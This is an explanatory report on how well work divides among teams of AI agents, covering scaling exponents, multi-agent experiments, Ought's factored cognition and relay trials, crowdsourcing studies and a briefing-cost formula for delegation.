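Teams did worse when each agent had too few resources. On two ARC-AGI-3 games, Park and colleagues split one agent's allowance of moves among five communicating agents, and the team did worse than one agent with the full allowance. On the digit task, the team of four trailed the independent agents for about the first hour. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a team of two did better than one attempt but no better than two independent attempts. Park and colleagues suggest that agents on Terminal-Bench can't reliably tell which of two unfinished solutions is better, so they don't know which findings to adopt. On the games and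 packing problems, agents can immediately compare solutions by the level reached or the score.

Every agent had the full task, so these gains came from agents learning what the others had found. The gains don't show that parts of the work needed little shared context, and the same agents, with the same resources, did worse when they couldn't share anything. The results fit better with Ho and Denain's allowance for occasional sharing, since a single finding could redirect another agent's work. But the agents that used such findings already knew the problem well, unlike a worker with a short brief.

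### Two agents or two attempts

A team can also look useful just because it gets more attempts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) measured this effect using a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 12 long tasks with automatic scorers. The agents in a team shared a forum but had no assigned work.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using 12 agent-hours on one task, which was to train a program that classifies the points in a network. One agent working for 12 hours scored 52.7 on average, two communicating agents working for 6 hours each scored 57.4, and the better of two independent agents working for 6 hours each scored 57.6. Two agents did better than one working for twice as long, but communicating did not measurably improve the score.

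Simple statistics predict almost the same result. If scores follow a bell curve, then

expected best of N attempts = average score + a × standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much scores vary between attempts, and a depends only on N. It is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. After six hours, a single agent averaged 52.0 with a standard deviation of about 10.5, so the better of two should score about 57.9. Another six hours of work raised a single agent's average by only 0.7 points.

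The comparison covers only one task. The researchers took each agent's six-hour score halfway through a 12-hour run rather than from a separate six-hour session, and agents with a shorter deadline might have worked differently.

Larger teams did benefit from communicating. On the same task, an average team of ten scored 79.0, while the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1. A team of ten did better than ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. But on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested a team of 100, it did worse than the best of ten separate teams of ten. They think members of a large team copy each other's successes too readily and settle on one solution.

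The biggest gain was on a Lean project with missing proofs, scored by the percentage of gaps an agent filled. The best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0, and the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. We would expect this if formal statements make good interfaces, because an agent can add another's finished proof to its own submission. But on the same task with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the independent agents scored about one point higher than the teams. A strong enough agent may be able to fill most of the gaps within its reach without help.

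Wang and colleagues also tested an arrangement much closer to the one in Ho and Denain's question, in which a manager agent assigned the work and collected reports. These teams did worse than both the forum teams and the independent agents on all three reported tasks. One task was to locate a hidden source of groundwater contamination from well measurements. The best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while forum teams averaged 76.5. Workers in the managed teams had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

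Qwen3.8-27B may be bad at dividing up work, as GPT-5 was when automatic frameworks used it to divide up the share-price problems, and a better lead agent might have found a better division. But on these tasks, dividing the work and limiting each worker's context produced worse results than letting every agent try the whole task alone.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem was far larger than any of these experiments. The problem, which had been open for about 90 years, was whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the flow breaks down, within a finite time.

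OpenAI's effort began on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the team consisted of 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison, the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens on this problem. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean. OpenAI told reporters that solving the problem had cost millions of dollars.

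If all 10,000 agents worked on it throughout, each wrote on average about 13 million tokens and sent about 270 messages, or three an hour. Each agent sent one message for every 48,000 tokens it wrote, so most of what the agents wrote wasn't communication. These averages don't show how much any agent needed to know about the others' work, because a message might have had one reader or thousands, and a single message might have changed the direction of the whole search.

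The run was fast. A single agent writing at the same rate would need about a hundred years to produce 130 billion tokens. But one agent might have needed far fewer tokens, since 10,000 agents working on an unsolved problem probably repeated each other's work and followed many ideas that led nowhere.

OpenAI's Noam Brown gave most of the credit to the model itself and less than 10 per cent to the use of many agents. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried that because such runs are so expensive, Understanding AI reports.

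## How returns fall as agents are added

A job that divides well among ten agents may not divide among a thousand. Brown's suggestion that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well on the Navier–Stokes problem as 10,000 is a guess about where a curve flattens. Economists who study research usually draw that curve with a single exponent, lambda:

rate of progress with N workers = N^lambda × rate of progress with one worker

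When lambda is 1, working in parallel wastes nothing, and 100 agents work 100 times as fast as one. At 0.7, they work about 25 times as fast. At 0.5, they work only 10 times as fast, so they use ten times as many agent-hours as one agent would have needed.

Amdahl's formula also gives falling returns, but unlike this curve, it has a ceiling. The table shows how fast a team would be, as a multiple of one agent's speed.

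| Agents | Lambda 0.5 | Lambda 0.7 | Lambda 1 | Amdahl, 10% serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 10,000 | just under 10 |

If lambda is constant, each tenfold increase in agents multiplies the speed by the same factor, however large the team is. Trammell objected to the standard growth models on the grounds that this can't go on forever.

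At ten agents, the columns for a lambda of 0.7 and for Amdahl's formula are almost the same, so a test on small teams can't show which curve a task follows. For example, Avalon's teams of up to nine agents took a third of the time a single agent did to reach about the same scores. That fits both a lambda of 0.5 and Amdahl's formula with a quarter of the work serial. But a team of 900 would be 30 times as fast as one agent with that lambda, and not quite 4 times as fast under Amdahl's formula.

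### Estimates for people and for agents

Economists infer lambda from records of how patents, crop yields or productivity changed as firms and countries spent more on research, because they can't rerun the same decade with a different number of scientists. Suppose a country doubles its researchers and progress speeds up by 41 per cent. Lambda could be 0.5, or it could be 1 if discoveries became harder to make in the meantime and each researcher now achieves 29 per cent less. The records would look the same in both cases. The added researchers may also be less able than the first ones, which would lower the estimate for a reason that doesn't apply to copies of a model.

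Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that lambda for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents is between 0.5 and 0.7. Understanding AI quotes him as calling this "very much in line" with economists' estimates for human teams, but doesn't give the tasks or team sizes behind the range. For 10,000 agents, the range implies a speedup of between 100 and 631 times. The match with human teams may be partly coincidence, since they lose time to uneven talent and slow training, while agents lose it to other things, such as all having the same idea.

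The first run of the Fermat formalisation took dozens of agents 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents did the job again in 28.7 hours, about 9 times as fast. These runs give only a rough estimate of lambda, because "dozens" is imprecise. If the first team had 50 agents, the second was 20 times as large and lambda is 0.74.

But the second team also wrote only a third as many tokens, which accounts for about half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. Its model was newer, and it started with 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved and a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. Its 1,000 agents together wrote only about three times as many tokens per hour as the first team, and if only that increase counts as the benefit of a larger team, lambda falls to 0.37. Neither value of lambda is very reliable. But the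 run does show that one lead and 999 helpers, with a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes, can finish a job of this kind without a specialised platform or a researcher directing them.

Some losses also come from the equipment. Before each agent had its own virtual machine, Anthropic's teams shared one, and more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk or processing power. Anyone who measured lambda on that setup would have mistaken hardware limits for a property of the mathematics.

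### The same result sooner, or a better result

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of teams of agents of different sizes. According to Understanding AI, the biggest gain came from going from one agent to ten, and gains beyond ten were much smaller. When the teams had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

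Any of the curves would predict part of this. If lambda is between 0.5 and 0.7, ten agents need 3 to 5 times as long as 100 agents to get equally far, so they should reach the larger team's two-hour score after 6 to 10 hours. By then the larger team would have made further progress. If the smaller teams catch up permanently, all the teams have reached a limit, which could be the maximum score on the test or the hardest problems the model can solve. In that case, the extra 90 agents only saved time.

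OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol look similar on a smaller scale. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares the model alone with its "ultra" setting, which runs four agents in parallel by default. The ultra setting scored 91.9 against 88.8 for the model alone on Terminal-Bench, 92.2 against 90.4 on BrowseComp, and 74.3 against 71.2 on SEC-Bench Pro, a security test. It also reached a given score in less time.

Four agents scored three points higher than a single agent on Terminal-Bench. The single agent had left only 11.2 points to gain, so the team gained more than a quarter of what remained. A small gain near the top of a scale is therefore poor evidence that extra agents are useless. The result on SEC-Bench Pro is more discouraging, because the same three-point gain was only about a tenth of what remained.

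More time isn't always a substitute for more agents, either. In Wang and colleagues' test, a second independent attempt helped far more than doubling one agent's working time. In one of Park and colleagues' games, only the team succeeded. If one agent would never have succeeded, the speedup is infinite and lambda is undefined. These results are the best evidence that teams can do work better as well as faster, though so far they come from a handful of tasks.

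In AI research, working faster may still lead to more capable models, because a company that finishes its experiments sooner can train its next model sooner. Brown doesn't expect teams of agents to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but hasn't ruled out a threefold speedup. In September 2026, Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had produced even a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development.

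### Naam's argument

In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion that parallel agents are useful mainly for speed. He thinks the gains on harder problems are logarithmic or weaker. With logarithmic gains, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points, so if going from 1 agent to 10 adds five points, going from 10 to 100 adds another five. Weaker gains shrink with each tenfold increase, possibly to nothing.

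Ord is criticising growth models in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, which is a lambda of 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software progress by about 2.6 at a given level of software. This is a lambda of nearly 1.4, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about 570 times as fast. In Ord's range, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by only 1.4 to 1.6.

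The difference matters because, in these models, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last. Suppose every doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of researchers and makes the next doubling 30 per cent harder. With a lambda of 0.5, the researchers together work 41 per cent faster after each doubling, so the next one takes a little less time and progress accelerates. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the researchers adds only a fixed amount to their speed, while the difficulty still grows by 30 per cent, so eventually each doubling takes longer than the one before.

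Naam gives OpenAI as one example of extra AI use producing little extra research. Token use per researcher there rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,000 times as many tokens. But the tokens didn't all come from teams of agents, and the number of experiments also depends on how many chips a company has to run them. The researchers may also have run better experiments, which this count wouldn't measure.

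A bigger problem with comparing Naam's curves to the growth models is that his show scores on hard problems, while theirs describe rates of progress. The two can look very different even for the same team. Suppose a score rises by 5 points whenever working time doubles, and lambda is a steady 0.5. A hundred agents work ten times as fast as one, which is equivalent to about 3.3 doublings of working time, so they are about 17 points ahead at any given moment. Ten thousand agents are about 33 points ahead. The score rises logarithmically with the number of agents, as Naam describes, even though lambda stays constant, so his evidence and Ord's estimate could both be right.

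A score that flattens faster than this is harder to dismiss, and the Opus 5.5 results may be an example. The test itself could still be causing the flattening, because a benchmark score can't exceed 100 per cent, whereas the rate of progress in a growth model has no such limit.

Naam's first summary chart stops at 100 agents, and his second extends the curves to a billion, though he says he wishes there were more data. Some of the models in such experiments also had little or no training in teamwork. Avalon's results suggest that such training can determine whether a team helps at all, so curves measured on untrained models partly reflect the lack of training. That explanation for the falling returns is becoming less convincing, as newer models also show most of their gains in the first ten agents.

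The growth models are no better supported on this point. Their lambda of 1 or 1.4 is an assumption about researchers, and no result from the tests of large teams comes near it. The closest is from Park and colleagues' team of five, but its large gain came from only four games. To that extent, Naam's scepticism about a lambda above 1 seems right. But his billion-agent curve extends the pattern found in small teams, and nobody knows whether that pattern continues.

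### Parts that interfere with each other

Lambda summarises the losses but doesn't show what causes them. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) analyses one cause in detail for agents that plan routes for robots on a shared floor. Each agent controls a few robots. In every round, the agents all start from the same plan, each looks for better routes for its own robots, and a coordinator checks the proposed routes.

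Two good proposals can make a bad plan if they send two robots through the same spot. The coordinator therefore groups agents whose robots can't affect each other, and accepts all the improvements from the group that gains the most. With 12 agents in three groups, the team keeps at least a third of the total gain. If every agent's robots could collide with every other agent's, each agent is its own group, and the coordinator accepts only one proposal per round, whether the team has 3 agents or 300. The larger team would only give it more proposals to choose from.

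On the larger task, six agents finished the search about twice as fast as one (in the median), which is a lambda of about 0.4. The coordinator could also test whether proposals from different groups worked together, since two robots that might collide often don't. When it accepted the best combination that passed, the team's search time fell by about 30 per cent. So a verifier that can check whole combinations recovers some of the loss without any change to the task.

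Software teams can also waste more of their work as they grow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. With the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that were merged into the game fell steeply as the team grew. The 80-agent teams running these models proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes and merged few of them. Teams running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because their agents avoided editing the same files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents edited the same files and kept merging their changes. All the games were bad, so a higher number of merged changes did not indicate a better product.

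The same researchers had a team of 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a task in which a flaw missed by one agent doesn't spoil another's work. The agents kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout a long run. In the code that agents working separately had also searched, the team found about as many flaws per token as the separate agents did. On work like this, returns may hold up well beyond ten agents, though the test didn't vary the size of the team.

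Extra agents can even make the result worse, which neither lambda nor Amdahl's formula allows for. Researchers from NTT Research and Harvard devised a "Flag Game", described by Thomson Reuters, in which each agent sees a small piece of a country's flag and the group has to agree on the country. Few agents can identify the flag alone. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in Croatian, reports that 16 agents were ideal. Smaller groups didn't see enough of the flag, and larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guess. The ideal number is specific to this game, but in general more agents bring in more information and make it harder to combine.

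The second force can dominate even in small groups. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, and divided the facts so that those known to all four agents favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running on other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

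### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model also tend to go wrong together. If ten people guess the weight of an ox, their errors partly cancel out. Ten people who all read the same wrong number in the newspaper are worth about one. For averages of this kind, statisticians use a formula for how many independent guesses a group is really worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

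Here r is the correlation between any two members' errors. If r is 0.3, ten agents are worth 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.3. This curve also has a ceiling, and a low one, because no number of agents is worth more than 1/r independent ones.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* reports that two different agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. The formula helps explain why. If the errors of 16 identical agents have a hypothetical correlation of 0.6, those agents are worth 1.6 independent ones, while two different agents with a hypothetical correlation of 0.2 are worth 1.7. In the paper, agents can differ in their models, prompts or tools, so a team doesn't necessarily need a second model supplier.

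When the agents divide the work, the same habit leads them to duplicate it. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment and 18 of them named their first code branch "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a team of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still hit similar failures. If a hundred agents pick their own research directions, they may explore only a dozen different ones.

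A lead can prevent some of this by assigning agents different directions. Park and colleagues got some variety just by having each agent claim a different approach. Agents that have worked on different things also vary more because their contexts differ, so Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own test teams.

Giving copies of a model different instructions won't remove a blind spot that comes from its training. If every copy misreads the same clause of a contract, adding more copies as reviewers won't catch the mistake. A different model may catch it, if it is good enough at the task and the team has a way to tell which reading is right. A proof checker or a good set of tests can pick out one correct answer among many wrong ones, but in a majority vote, three copies of the mistaken model would outvote the one model that got it right. Mixing models also doesn't help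 when robots need the same floor space.

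## Trials in which people worked without shared context

When a team of agents does badly, it is hard to tell whether the work is difficult to split or the models are poor at teamwork. This is less of a problem in trials with people, because people have a lot of practice at working together. In several such trials, each person saw only a small piece of the job.

### Factored cognition

Many of these trials come from Ought, a non-profit whose founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, wanted to know how much hard thinking people can do in small pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as dividing sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. The factored cognition hypothesis is that this works even for hard problems, when each person sees one small question and knows nothing about the problem it came from.

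The idea was part of a plan for safe AI. Paul Christiano, who sat on Ought's board, proposed building a powerful system from many copies of a weaker one that imitates a person. Each copy would do a few minutes' work, because developers can collect plenty of examples of what people do in ten minutes but hardly any of what they do in ten years. The plan therefore works only if hard problems can be divided into pieces that take only minutes.

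One of the open-ended questions that Stuhlmüller hoped such systems would answer is whether to have a medical procedure. Suppose it is a knee operation for a 62-year-old warehouse worker. The person who gets this question might ask three others:

- How much more does the operation reduce pain than physiotherapy does, in people over 60? (Whoever gets this one can split it again, into what trials found for the operation and what they found for physiotherapy.)
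- How often does the operation cause serious complications?
- How long do patients have to stay off physical work?

Someone looking up trials of physiotherapy doesn't need to know about the operation or the warehouse. The first person gets back three short answers and weighs them. But suppose the patient takes a blood-thinning drug, which makes complications more likely. If the second question didn't mention the drug, the answer will understate the risk, and the person who answered it will have no way of knowing.

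People on the same level of a tree like this can work at the same time. If each person asks three questions and this continues for five levels, there are 363 subquestions and 485 steps in total, but the longest chain has only 11 steps (five rounds of asking, one of answering and five of combining). Splitting the work could therefore make it up to 44 times as fast as one person doing every step, though one person who could see the whole problem might not need most of those steps.

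Ought (2018) tested question trees late that year in seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI and similar organisations. They mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each person usually had 90 seconds to answer a question or split it into smaller questions. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

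Ought called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that it hadn't yet tested the hardest part of the idea. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. That limit is also closer to the position of an agent with a short brief.

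### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought's other trial that autumn was relay programming, an idea from the programmer Buck Shlegeris. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes the trial. Players worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to write notes and code. A new player then took over the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until somebody found the right answer.

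The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The average is a poor summary, however, because only 25 of the problems had more than five players.

One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten-minute turn reading. The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a small task that made sense by itself. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write without understanding the rest of the problem.

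Finding a mistake in ten minutes was much harder. In the longest chain, one wrong line of code went uncorrected through all 41 players and probably kept them from the answer. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded that people can solve some problems by relay, but less efficiently than one person working alone, at least when the players are inexperienced. They didn't run a proper comparison with solo players, and some volunteers couldn't have solved these problems alone either. Goldhaber later said there wasn't much to conclude about factored cognition, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the failures. The trial also couldn't show a gain in speed, because only one person worked on a chain at a time.

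### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) then ran a trial that let it measure mistakes better. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert picked quotations that counted against the subclaims. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

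Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the full set of steps, the method passed 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. But Ought chose the cut-offs for that result after seeing the data, and two other choices gave 59 and 55 per cent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

With one set of cut-offs, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. There was no subclaim that the politics was the reason for the excitement, and the reviewer in fact cared about the film's artistic approach to history.

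Other claims passed because the evidence against them was too spread out to quote. One was that a film was about high school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but this was hard to show in a 200-character quotation. Anyone who read the whole review, at most a few pages long, could have seen the mistake. Even this very small task had information dependence, and more judges wouldn't have supplied the missing context.

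### Small jobs for strangers

Other researchers split up work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) connected Mechanical Turk to Microsoft Word so that a writer could pay a crowd to shorten or proofread a text. About 30 per cent of the work on open-ended tasks was poor. One worker corrected only one spelling mistake in a paragraph full of errors. Another replaced a word mid-sentence with a list of ten synonyms.

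Find-fix-verify has three stages. To shorten a paragraph, up to ten workers mark passages that seem too long, and the system keeps those that at least a fifth of the workers marked. Three to five others then rewrite each passage; they can see the whole paragraph but can change only that passage. A third group votes out any rewrites that contain errors or change the meaning.

Workers cut five texts to between 78 and 90 per cent of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. Workers proofreading five other texts caught 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29 of them, while Word's grammar checker found 15. Most problems of this kind are contained in one sentence, so a worker who can see the paragraph has enough context.

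Separate edits could still clash. One technical sentence described two groups of bits and gave the name of each in brackets. One worker cut the name of one group and another cut the description of the other, so the two no longer matched, although each cut was reasonable by itself. Voting may also help copies of one model less than it helped these strangers, because the copies tend to share mistakes.

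Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge in 2011, a system that let workers make some of the decisions about how to divide a task. For an encyclopedia article, one worker wrote an outline, others each found a fact for one heading, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. The system then joined the paragraphs together. Five articles about New York City took an average of 36 small tasks and cost $3.26 each. Raters gave them 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for articles by single workers who were each paid about as much as a whole group.

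A city guide is easy to split because its sections hardly depend on each other. The single workers also wrote only about 60 per cent as much, so they may have lacked patience more than ability. CrowdForge similarly reports that no individual would make a table comparing family cars, even for more than a whole group was paid to make one. An agent will usually write the whole article or fill in the whole table if asked, so agents probably don't get this benefit from splitting.

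A harder job was to turn a scientific paper about hit songs into a news story. Here the researchers designed the division with two professional journalists, and some stages took several attempts. It cost about $100. Many workers wrote good opening sentences about the main finding, that songs become popular partly because other people like them. None mentioned another important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would succeed. (Plenty of professional reporters had missed this too, according to the paper's author.)

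Methods like these work less well when the plan has to change. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) found in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that fixed workflows hinder complex work, because goals and plans change as people do it. Suppose one worker is designing a shop's website while another builds its database, and the first design makes the owner realise that customers need to book appointments. Both workers now have the wrong instructions, and neither has the authority or the context to rewrite the other's.

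Structure was still useful to the workers, so the researchers looked for ways to make it more flexible. Bernstein (2017) describes crowds structured like organisations, with software that let them reorganise during a project. They took on product design, software and games, which earlier crowdsourcing hadn't managed. A lead agent can also change its plan, much faster than a human manager could, but it still has to discover that the plan is wrong. In the website example, that means hearing what the owner said about the design.

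### The relay repeated with language models

Researchers have since given language models similar jobs. EleutherAI found that splitting up arithmetic problems let GPT-3 solve some it otherwise couldn't. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) replaced crowd workers with newer models in *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* Their success was mixed and depended partly on the skills each subtask needed.

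*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun of relay programming, and it includes the comparison that Ought's trial lacked. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, and pressing one button gives the agent three moves to finish the operation before everything stops. The agent has to work all this out. Each attempt, or "life", starts from a different position, so knowing the rules helps but remembering a list of moves doesn't.

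A single agent played eight lives and remembered all of them. In the relay, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. A note of that length could state all the rules, and agents that received such a note from the game's designer nearly always did well. But all six models learned less in the relay than when a single agent played all eight lives. For four of the models, the relay of eight agents got about as far as a single agent had after four lives.

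Liu then changed what the agents passed on. The table shows scores out of 5, averaged over the last four lives, for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where the relay did worst compared with the single agent.

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Relay, each note based on the last note and one life | 1.65 |
| Relay, each note based on the full record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| Relay, each agent gets the full record | 4.29 |
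| One agent throughout | 4.24 |

Choosing the ten worst games exaggerates the difference. Across all 56 games, the ordinary relay scored 3.77, the relay with notes based on the full record scored 4.16, and the single agent scored 4.41.

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every life itself. The programmers in Ought's relay trial could use up their ten minutes reading everything, whereas a model can read a long record in seconds. Lack of shared context therefore limits agents less than Ought's trial suggests, provided that the record is short enough for the model to use well.

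Most of the loss came from basing each note on the last one. An agent that sees a lamp blink without knowing why has little reason to mention it, so if the next agent sees the lamp blink under different conditions, it can't compare the two cases. In games that Sol could solve within two lives, the relay lost almost nothing. Telling agents to revise the old note, or to list what was still uncertain, barely helped. Letting them write 1,500 characters raised the score on the ten worst games from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because they had room for observations they couldn't yet explain.

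Liu tested agents working in turn, but agents working at the same time would probably have similar trouble. If eight agents each played one life and sent a lead 300 characters, none would know which of its observations would matter once combined with the others'. The lead would do better to read all eight records, but then the lead would be doing all the thinking. This suggests that splitting is safest when each worker can reach a finished conclusion alone, as the people looking up facts about New York could.

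People may be better than AI agents at handing over unfinished learning. Liu describes a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games, with each person playing two lives and leaving a message for the next. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But those players could pass on a route through the game, which was useless in Liu's games, so nobody yet knows whether people would do better than AI agents on Liu's test.

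Agents do seem to share one weakness with Ought's judges, in that they often don't fill in missing information. When one of Sol's notes left out a fact about the rules, the writer of the next note added it only 14 per cent of the time, despite having just played another life. Reading faster doesn't help, because the missing fact isn't in the text. A worker with a short, plausible brief may carry on without the missing fact, as the person who answered the question about knee operations did.

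## How much paid work has this structure

No survey or database records how much context the parts of each paid task share. There are therefore no figures to test whether most economically relevant tasks can be split, as Ho and Denain at Epoch AI believe, or whether most can't, as sceptics believe.

In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Ju (2026) came closest to answering how much paid work has this structure, but studied the narrower question of how much work several people or agents can do correctly without coordinating. Ju uses a test from the theory of distributed databases. A task passes if new information never forces anyone to take back an earlier conclusion. For example, the task passes when five analysts each study a different region's market, because the fifth report doesn't invalidate the other four. It fails when four divisions each claim part of a $2 million research budget, since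 one division's claim can make another's impossible.

Forty-eight of 65 common business workflows (74 per cent) passed. So did 42 per cent of 13,417 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation.

Neither figure measures shared context. Ju counted only workflows that already broke down into at least two subtasks, so the 74 per cent is a share of work selected for being divisible. Nine of the 48 are sequences in which each worker has to wait for the one before. A sequence passes the test no matter how much each worker has to read before starting. The test covers only correctness, so the sections of a report can pass even if their styles clash.

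The test also has other features that make work look harder to split than it is. All 17 workflows that failed involve sharing out something limited, such as money, staff or stock. That often takes very little shared context, because a manager can give each division a fixed share at the start and then let the divisions work separately. When Ju reclassified ten of the workflows under other reasonable assumptions, three got a different result. The O*NET labels are even less reliable, because GPT-4.1 mini assigned them from short descriptions of each task. Its labels had agreed well with Ju's own on the 65 workflows, but nobody has checked either set against people at work.

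### Tasks, hours, pay or jobs

Any count also depends on the unit used. Ju attributes the gap between 74 and 42 per cent to the difference in units, since the workflows are work for teams of two to five, while a single worker does an O*NET task.

Counting hours or pay instead of projects can change the answer just as much. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 240 real freelance projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but the averages were about $633 and 29 hours because some projects were much larger. The cheaper half therefore accounts for at most 16 per cent of the pay, and the shorter half for at most 20 per cent of the hours. If the cheaper half could be split and the rest could not, the share of work that could be split would be 50 per cent by number of projects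 but at most 16 per cent by pay.

Counting whole jobs is stricter than counting tasks, because a job qualifies only if all of its tasks can be split. If every job consisted of ten tasks and six of them could be split, 60 per cent of tasks would qualify but no jobs would. Ho and Denain wrote about tasks and didn't say how to weight them.

### What it costs to brief a worker

Someone deciding whether to split a particular job doesn't need a census. A rough test is enough. Suppose each subtask takes a worker h hours, and costs the lead b hours to brief and m hours to check and merge. One agent doing n subtasks alone needs n × h hours. A team with unlimited workers still needs n × (b + m) hours of the lead's time, and the lead can do only one thing at a time. So

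speedup ≤ h / (b + m)

A job with 20 two-hour subtasks takes one agent 40 hours. A lead agent could instead delegate the subtasks, spending 15 minutes on each brief and 15 minutes merging each result. If it writes all the briefs (5 hours), waits for the last worker (2 hours) and then merges everything (5 hours), the job takes 12 hours. If it merges early results while later workers are still busy, the job can take 10 hours, which reaches the ceiling of a fourfold speedup. Eight workers are enough to reach that ceiling, and adding more doesn't raise it.

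The number of subtasks cancels out of the formula, so a bigger job of the same kind has the same ceiling. Gustafson described a better case, in which the serial part hardly grew with the problem. Here each extra subtask adds half an hour of serial work.

Cheaper briefing or checking can move work across the line.

| Subtask | Brief | Check and merge | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
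| 2 hours | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 6.7 |
| 2 hours | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.3 |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 |

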